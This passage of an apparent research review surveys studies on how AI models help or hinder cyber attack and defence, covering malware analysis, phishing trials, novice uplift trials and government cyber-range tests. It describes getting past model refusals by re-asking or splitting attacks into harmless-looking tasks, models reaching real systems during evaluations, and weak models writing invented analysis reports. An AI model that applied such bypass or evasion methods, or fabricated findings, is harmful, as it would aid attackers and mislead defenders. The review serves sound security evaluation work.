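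The way people used the model mattered more than how often they used it. Nine of the ten best performers with a model asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it, then continued on their own. The worst ten asked about twice as many questions per function as the best ten. A quick summary seems to have helped, while repeated questions often meant that the analyst or the model was stuck.

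The study used models such as GPT-4o, which are now old, and the participants couldn't run the programs. Basque and colleagues also left out deliberate obfuscation. Their result therefore supports giving junior analysts a model for ordinary code, but provides little evidence about heavily disguised malware.

### Models that work without an analyst

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. They used seven of the eight points from the original scoring and compared the models with the ten people who had gained understanding fastest on each program.

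| | First program (of 7) | Second program (of 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 | 75 and 47 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | 10.5 and 11 minutes for the three models together |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | |

Kimi K3 is an open model, so a defender with enough hardware could run it without sending a sensitive file to another company. Small models that run on an ordinary workstation did much worse. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, did poorly partly because it had trouble finding the right code. It averaged 3.2 on the first program when it had to look up each piece of code itself, but 6.8 when the researchers gave it the whole decompiled program at once.

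The weakest models failed in a more troubling way, by inventing findings. In twelve of the seventeen runs that scored zero, the model had barely looked at the program but still wrote a complete report. A busy analyst could mistake such a report for a real analysis.

The strong models may also have had an unfair advantage, because the programs and their source code were public before developers trained some of the models. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiarity with a program can matter. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse a well-known compression program with about 200 altered lines, and it succeeded every time, in about ten minutes and for about $2. On a new compression program of realistic size, the model took 95 minutes, cost $31 and failed to finish one of the eight versions. A new but very small program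 was as easy as the familiar one. The two programs in the human study were both small and public, so a model's speed on them may not predict its speed on new malware.

### What protection does to a model's score

To avoid these problems, Spence and colleagues spent more than 5,000 hours of expert work building 19 private programs averaging nearly 17,000 lines. They compiled the programs in different ways and protected many of the copies with both obfuscation and measures that stop an analyst from inspecting the program as it runs. This gave 262 test programs with six tasks each.

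With the other settings held constant, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6. Claude Fable 5.1, second best on the unprotected programs, fell from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, but each point cost 1.5 times as much. Anyone who tested only on unprotected code would have greatly overestimated how much Claude Fable 5.1 would help against a protected program.

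Four of the 19 programs imitated malware without doing real harm. The models had to work out what each program did to a computer and undo it while preserving the user's own data. GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.72 out of 6 on these programs and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.06, while the other six publicly available models scored below 0.5. An incomplete clean-up earned nothing, so a model with a low score may still have understood part of what a program did.

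GPT-6 Astra scored best but was the hardest model to use. It gave no gradable result on 81 of the 262 programs, largely because its safeguards blocked the work. It had no graded result for any of the games, even though it accepted most of the imitation malware. Its scores exclude the ungraded programs. A malware analyst would need either the verified access that AI companies have begun to offer or a weaker model that accepts the task.

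### Convincing answers that are wrong

Spence and colleagues also tested models without safeguards or spending limits. GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 88% of its attempts, and when it had four attempts at each program, at least one succeeded 99.2% of the time. The researchers knew which attempts were right because they had written the programs, but an analyst with four different accounts of a new piece of malware would have no known answers to check them against. Astra produced both successful and unsuccessful attempts for 69 of the programs, and nobody has yet tested how well a person or a model could choose between them.

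Older models made errors that were harder to notice. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested how well models could restore disguised code to something close to the original. One of its measures, "semantic preservation", estimates how much of the original meaning the restored code keeps. Scores fell as the researchers combined more kinds of obfuscation. ChatDEOB, a model trained for this task, dropped from 78% at the lightest level to 58% at the heaviest. DeepSeek-R1, a general model that reasons step by step before answering, scored 63% at the heaviest level.

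Against one kind of obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1's cleaned-up code was about 27% less complex than the obfuscated version, but it scored lower for meaning, at 82% compared with 86%. The model had made the program easier to read but less accurate, and an analyst who read only the cleaned-up version would have had no warning that something was missing. The scores are only estimates, because the researchers couldn't run the decompiled code to test whether both versions behaved the same.

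*Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) compares human analyses of Linux malware done with and without a model's help. Those done with the model were of similar or better quality. For one program, the model correctly identified how operators sent commands to the malware, but gave a simplified, incorrect version of the web address it contacted. If the analyst had published that address as an indicator of compromise, other companies would have blocked an address the malware never used and left the real one open.

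### What faster analysis does to the workload

Models can help attackers produce more variants and help analysts examine them faster. Suppose a security company receives 100 variants of a piece of malware in a month and spends eight hours on each. The next month, attackers use a model to produce 200 variants, and analysts use one to cut the time per variant to four hours. The attackers send the malware to 1,000 companies in each month. Each variant's fingerprint protects every company except the first to receive that variant.

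| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | 100 | 200 |
| Hours of analysis per variant | 8 | 4 |
| Total workload | 800 hours | 800 hours |
| Companies that receive each variant | 10 | 5 |
| Companies attacked before a fingerprint exists | 100 | 200 |
| Companies that a fingerprint protects | 900 | 800 |

The analysts have no more work, but twice as many companies face an unidentified file. The example assumes that the analysts finish before the second company receives the file. Faster analysis makes this more likely when copies arrive over several days, but makes no difference when the attacker sends them all within an hour.

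If every company received its own variant, the analysts could spend only 48 minutes on each of the 1,000 files without exceeding 800 hours. A model could analyze some programs that quickly. At GPT-6 Astra's average cost of $13.50 per program in the public test, the whole batch would cost $13,500. Someone would also have to check the reports, because 12% of Astra's attempts in the test without safeguards failed at least one task. At that rate, about 120 of the 1,000 reports would be unreliable.

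## Experiments with people: phishing and help for novices

Trials like the one Basque and colleagues ran with analysts can also measure what attackers gain from a model. Researchers can compare how many people fall for phishing messages written by a model and by a person, or how many security tasks people complete with and without a model. Phishing trials are fairly common because many organisations already send their staff mock phishing emails as training. Trials of attack skills are rare, and newer models had overtaken the ones tested in the main trial before its results appeared.

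### The 2024 trial

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of phishing email and recorded who clicked the link.

| Email | Personal detail | Clicked |
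|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | Mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Written by experts | One message about research jobs for the whole group | 54% |
| Fully automated | The recipient's own work and interests | 54% |
| Automated, with a person checking | The recipient's own work and interests | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 72%. The automated emails clearly drew more clicks than the spam, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of 20 percentage points between the model and the experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) is the journal version of this study and reports the same click rates from the same trial.

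The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one email for everyone in their group, while the tool wrote a new one for each person. The trial therefore shows that a model with personal details did about as well as a good template, but not how an expert would have done with the same details.

Models had improved quickly to reach that point. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with 112 people, in which GPT-4's emails got click rates of up to 44%, against up to 79% for emails that people had written using psychological techniques. In a 2023 IBM test described by SecurityWeek, a human-written email got a click rate of 14%, against 11% for an AI-written one. SecurityWeek also reports that the security training company Hoxhunt found AI 31% less effective than human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March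 2025.

Hoxhunt's experiment drew on 2.5 million users, but the company sells protection against the threat it measured. According to Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025*, one of the AI's two tasks was to improve an attack people had already written. An AI win on that task would show that a person and a model together beat a person alone.

### How good the automated research was

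Heiding and colleagues' tool used GPT-4o to search the web for each person and write a profile, usually from two to five sources. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described someone else. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they spent about 23 minutes researching each person and 10 minutes writing each email. Correcting the tool's research and writing took less than three minutes.

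The participants gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, which made the search easier. An attacker targeting Brackwater's finance manager would have similar information, but there is probably less online about many of the other 300 employees than about academics.

A larger study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), started with only the email addresses of the 7,741 employees of a German university. It found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses. The tool had no information to personalise emails to the other 48%.

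### Personalised emails to university staff

Czybik and colleagues sent personalized emails written by models to 3,310 of the employees who had public information available. Of the 3,177 emails that arrived, 330 (10.4%) led to a click. (The study gives 10.0%, the share of emails sent.) A senior researcher wrote to another 100 employees by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each, and 24 of the 99 who received an email clicked. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but the researcher still clearly did better than the models.

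This differs from the 2024 result partly because the expert now personalised every email and the models were weaker. The researchers used small open models on their own hardware because of the university's privacy rules and because they assumed an attacker would want secrecy. ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a small side test with volunteers, so a current commercial model would probably narrow the gap.

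The study's main claim is that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate. It gives a factor of 2.74, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from an institute involved in the research, gives 2.4. Both figures exaggerate the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may behave differently. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

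| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by models | Generic, written by a model | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A moderate amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The six generic groups with public information had an average click rate of 5.9%, so personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but some of it may come from the subject of the emails. The personalised ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones asked people to reset a password or fill in a survey.

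Personalisation made almost no difference for people who had a lot of public information about them. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the telling details, whereas a short profile kept the email focused on a few facts. Better models may not have this weakness, but until someone repeats the trial with them, it would be wrong to assume that more information about a person always makes an email more convincing.

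### From a click to a compromise

After a victim clicks a link, most attackers still need them to enter a password or run a program. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) recorded clicks separately from data entry for 9,129 employees of an American university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote emails from the same instructions, and all the emails appeared to come from inside the university.

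| Subject | Writer | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | Person | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| | GPT-4 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | Person | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| | GPT-4 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer from a stranger | Person | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| | GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0.9% |

Altogether 1,052 people clicked, and 463 of them (44%) entered data. The share was 50% for the supervisor's request and 23% for the job offer, so the rate at which clicks lead to stolen passwords varies. It may be much lower in real attacks. Bethany and colleagues cite a study of actual phishing campaigns in which at least 7.4% of visitors to the fake pages gave up their credentials. A second check at login can still keep out an attacker who has the password.

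The subject of the email mattered far more than whether GPT-4 or a person wrote it. Across all three subjects, 5.4% of people entered data after a GPT-4 email and 4.8% after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 did better with the eclipse, but that result rests on one email from each. The researchers had also edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in subject, urgency and personal detail, which may have removed some of a skilled writer's advantage.

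Trials can overstate an attacker's success because the organisers usually ensure that the emails get past the spam filter. This mattered less at the German university, where the commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. Other features of the trials lower the click rate. Czybik and colleagues had to warn all employees about the phishing exercise, and only half of the recipients in Bethany and colleagues' trial opened the email.

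The click rate also matters less when an attacker can write to a whole company. Suppose Brackwater's attackers send all 300 employees a generic email, 4% of them click and 44% of those enter a password. The attackers can expect about five passwords, with over a 99% chance of getting at least one. Personalisation that raised the click rate to 10% would bring about 13 passwords, but one could be enough to get in. Personalisation would help more if the attackers needed the finance manager's password in particular, or wanted to send only a few emails to avoid attention.

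Surveys are further removed from real attacks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the amount of workplace detail in AI-written emails and asked people whether they would open the link. Participants knew the messages were simulated, and the study distinguishes this "click intention" from observed clicking.

### Older people and long conversations

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on one. Given the size of the group, the true rate could be from about 6% to 18%. Heiding and Lermen call these 12 people "compromised", but they recorded only clicks. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful.

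The trial shows that AI-written phishing emails can fool older people, but it doesn't measure uplift because nobody received a human-written one. The results are also too weak to rank the models. Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails and OpenAI's got none from 33, but if the true click rate were 5% for both, 33 emails would get no clicks almost one time in five.

A model may help more with a scam that takes weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds an emotional relationship with the victim before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a model. They trusted the model significantly more, and 46% (about ten people) did what it asked, compared with 18% (about four) for the human operator. The trial is too small to reliably estimate the size of the advantage, but it compared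 the model with a human, which the trial with older people did not.

### Security tasks with a 2025 chatbot

Early evidence on technical skill came mostly from expert judgement. Verdict reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute, working with the security consultancy Trail of Bits, had found models could help novices with some malicious tasks. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, later commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial.

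Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. The participants ranged from novices to technical people with some security background. They had eight hours for three complete attack chains, which covered moving through networks, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

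On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with access to a model for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them, but the models may still have had an effect. For example, if 40 novices worked with a model and 40 without, and 38% of the first group and 20% of the second completed the chain, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost 40 points.

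The models helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", and think access to AI gave people either the basic knowledge or the motivation to keep going. Among participants who finished a task, novices were 2.2 times as fast with a model and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If the models enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, the true gain in speed would be larger than the measured one.

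Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. Repeated refusals lost them time, so an attacker with an equally capable open model that rarely refuses might gain more.

### The same tasks with an agent

RAND published these results in May 2026 and a follow-up in June that made them largely out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

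Participants in the first trial used models as chatbots, while the follow-up used newer models as agents. The two studies therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them act. One agent also took advantage of what another model had already done to the target, which made at least part of its task easier.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is likely but untested, because no novices took part in the follow-up. A novice might not notice that a process had stalled, or might give up on installing the software. An easy test would be to give a few dozen beginners the same agent and challenges.

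No other published trial of attack skills has a design comparable to RAND's, and AI developers have mostly tested models working alone. Two smaller studies look at learners in capture-the-flag contests, where players solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice who used an AI agent, and reports that it made the field easier to enter. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 contestants, all with access to AI. Neither study had a randomised group without AI, so they can describe how people work with a model but can't measure how much it improves their performance.

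### Whether beginners gain most

Novices gained more than technical participants in RAND's trial, and more than experts in Basque and colleagues' trial. But RAND's result could be due to chance, and the other trial involved reading code, not carrying out attacks.

A large contest seems to support them. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges over 72 hours in November 2025. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, from the same site, reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%.

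This contest is weaker evidence than it looks. Teams chose whether to use AI, and those that connected an agent may have been more committed than the average human team. The advantage also has to shrink among the strongest teams, because a team that solves 30 of 36 challenges can't improve by more than a fifth. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contest, found the largest advantage, 3.89 times, on challenges of medium difficulty. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, although elite AI teams worked three to four times as fast.

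Who gains most probably depends on whether the model can finish the task alone. If it can, a beginner with an agent gets almost the same result as an expert with one, and so gains far more. If it can't, someone has to notice and correct its mistakes, which a beginner may be unable to do. Which tasks a model can finish alone changes with every new model. Almost no one with a chatbot could complete RAND's harder chains in 2025, but by April 2026 an agent could complete them with hardly any help.

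This also helps explain why Anthropic and RAND seem to disagree about the same period. Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between skill and risk among accounts banned up to March 2026, while most of RAND's participants failed the harder tasks even with a model. But Anthropic's risk score doesn't measure whether an attack worked. Banned users also had as much time as they liked, could choose easy targets and may have used agents. RAND's trial is better evidence of how much a chatbot helps an ordinary beginner, but it provides little evidence about a determined criminal with a current agent.

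### Volunteers and undefended targets

Volunteers differ from criminals in ways that could raise or lower the measured uplift. They don't risk arrest or depend on the result for income. Eight hours is also short, since real intruders often have days or weeks. A beginner who failed in a day might have succeeded in a week, with or without a model.

The targets in RAND's challenges did nothing to stop the attack. A real company may isolate a computer, call in investigators or lock accounts, as in the Storm-0940 attack. An agent that solves a challenge in under an hour might set off an alarm on a monitored network in the first few minutes. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend tests with active defenders, although these cost more and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

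## Tests of how well models find and exploit flaws

Claude Code solved each of RAND's challenges in less than an hour, so the challenges can no longer show which of two good models is better. Governments and security companies have built harder tests that measure what a model can do alone, usually as an agent, when someone directs it at a target. How much of that ability a criminal could use depends on access, safeguards and the target's defenders.

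### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | The model's task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenge | Break into one small target with a deliberate weakness | Retrieving a hidden piece of text |
| Known flaw | Write an exploit for a flaw the testers have named | Usually, making the target run code of the model's choosing |
| Real software | Reach a stated goal on an ordinary product in which nobody has planted a flaw | Reaching the goal, which the testers can verify |
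| Simulated network | Carry an attack through many machines | Reaching the end of the attack, though testers often count the steps too |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its isolated challenges by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any expert challenges before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed them 73% of the time.

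That score depends partly on the limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI averaged five runs of up to 50 million tokens. A lower limit can reduce the same model's score, so results from different testers are rarely comparable. An isolated challenge also tests only one skill, whereas an attack on Brackwater Pumps would link dozens of steps.

### Exploits for known flaws

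In 2024 Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). The agent exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, but only 7% without it. Every other model they tried failed on all 15. Newer models have long since beaten these scores, but the experiment showed that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills.

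Current tests use harder targets. ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can build a complete exploit for a given flaw. The security vendor MindFort says the test covers 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to make a real version of Chrome run code that the model chooses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

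A test that a model passes completely can't measure further improvement. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym.

Part of the drop may come from familiarity, as in Spence and colleagues' tests, because older flaws often have public write-ups that a model could have seen in training. The recent flaws may also be harder, and the scores are consistent with both explanations. Either way, 39% is the more useful figure for defenders, because attackers such as exploit_agent's operators target recently patched flaws.

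### Flaws that nobody has reported

The security company Irregular tests models on current software and hardware in which nobody has planted a weakness. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges. Some require the model to discover a new flaw, and others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic set-up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
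|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The testers' difficulty ratings therefore poorly predict how well a model will do, at least below the elite level. The overall increase in performance is large enough to matter however the challenges are sorted.

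GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system and one in a modern mobile phone. It found another in a browser component, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised web page can do. An attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular, which carried out the evaluation with OpenAI, is reporting the flaws to the people who can fix them. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on flaws whose details Irregular is withholding.

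*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with an AI agent called ARTEMIS at finding flaws in a university's real network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second, with nine valid flaws, though 18% of its reports were wrong. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The trial used 2025 models, so current agents would probably do better.

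Defenders can also use models to find flaws. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of the institute's cloud platform for faulty settings, and found and fixed several real problems. People directed the search, so the result is better evidence that models are useful to a security team than that models can work alone.

### The Last Ones

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

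In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was still making progress near the limit of 100 million tokens per run, so AISI expects that a higher limit would have helped.

A model must be very reliable at each step to finish a long chain of them. If each of 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish the whole chain three times in ten (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). At 98.4%, it would finish six times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent can retry them, but the arithmetic helps explain why scores on whole networks can rise suddenly after years of gradual improvement on single tasks.

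Success rates rose quickly. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, up from three, though with so few runs the increase could be due to chance. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts. The gains weren't confined to one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, The Decoder reported, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones.

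AISI has tested models since November 2023 and tracks the longer trend with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, for tasks completed 80% of the time. Later models have exceeded the earlier projections.

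Machine attempts are also cheap. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, while 20 hours of an expert's time would cost about $4,800 at the $500,000 salary in Google DeepMind's study. However, the expert is supposed to finish, and Opus 4.6 got only halfway on average. An attacker also pays for failed runs, and at three successes in ten, each success takes more than three runs on average.

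### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no weak route planted for the model to find, unlike The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it, although AISI had expected it to remain difficult for some time.

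AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
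| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The "five hours" in headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, so it doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

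AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. A model that only applied familiar techniques might have got stuck in a network with no planted weakness.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
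- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watching for an intruder and responding.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started as if an attacker already had a foothold.

The lack of internet access may have made the work harder. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways to break in.

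The set-up error matters mainly because it means Zero Energy provides little evidence of how well the models would get into Brackwater's network. The result is much better evidence of what they could do once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds reliably on this network, since a model that succeeded three times in four would have such a streak only about 3% of the time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they don't show how often it would succeed against different companies. Running it once on each of a dozen new ranges would be more informative than another dozen runs on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't establish that it can't do the task, since AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

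Both Astra models have OpenAI's highest risk rating for cybersecurity, "Critical". A model meets the threshold if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating under the second criterion.

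Irregular, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if Irregular reserves "hardened" for targets that are better defended than a small network where the attacker starts inside. The disagreement shows how much the rating depends on the definition of "hardened". AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model may be able to do more than a particular cyber range requires.

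KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC responded the same day by telling organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Exposing fewer systems addresses the stage that Zero Energy largely skipped.

### Why an attacker can do less than a tested model

AISI could use GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but most attackers can't. OpenAI offers the more permissive version only to approved security users, through its Daybreak programme, and monitors their use. Anthropic promised not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes how the company instead let technology vendors use the model to find and fix flaws in their products, through Project Glasswing.

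The public versions refuse many harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting an answer, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one. But an attack like the one on Zero Energy needs more than one answer, and repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice the account. Dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did, is a more serious problem for these safeguards. OpenAI says it has improved how the safeguards handle context across conversations, which should help against that method.

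Even an attacker with full access has to stay unnoticed, but The Last Ones did not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. In Irregular's separate tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It scored only 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its large improvement elsewhere.

A small risk of detection per action adds up. If an agent takes 200 actions inside a network and each has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that someone acts on, it would finish unnoticed only about 13% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per action, it would finish unnoticed about 82% of the time. The chance in Brackwater may be closer to 0.1% than 1%, because it has no security team reading alerts at night. The intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, while GPT-6.2 Astra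 needed less than one day.

There is some evidence that the ability carries over to real systems. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as exposed login details, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. These incidents show that a model can get into a real organisation without discovering a zero-day, but they don't show how it would do against an alert defender.

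Many criminals have little use for models' most advanced abilities. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers don't need zero-days while years-old flaws still work. Like CISA, the NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 exploited no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. If criminals can't get access to the best model, a weaker one could therefore do more damage by attacking poorly maintained systems.

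### How far behind the open models are

The NCSC attributes the lower cost of such attacks largely to attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without permission. A reseller's customers still depend on a provider that can detect and block them, but users of open models, also called open-weight models, do not. Because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, these users can often also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

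Some of these models hardly need such changes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

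The remaining protection is the time open models take to catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on isolated tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than isolated tasks.

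The open models were also cheaper. A run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. Repeated runs would help if the failures were mostly due to chance, but would do little if the model always stopped at the same step because it lacked the skill to complete it.

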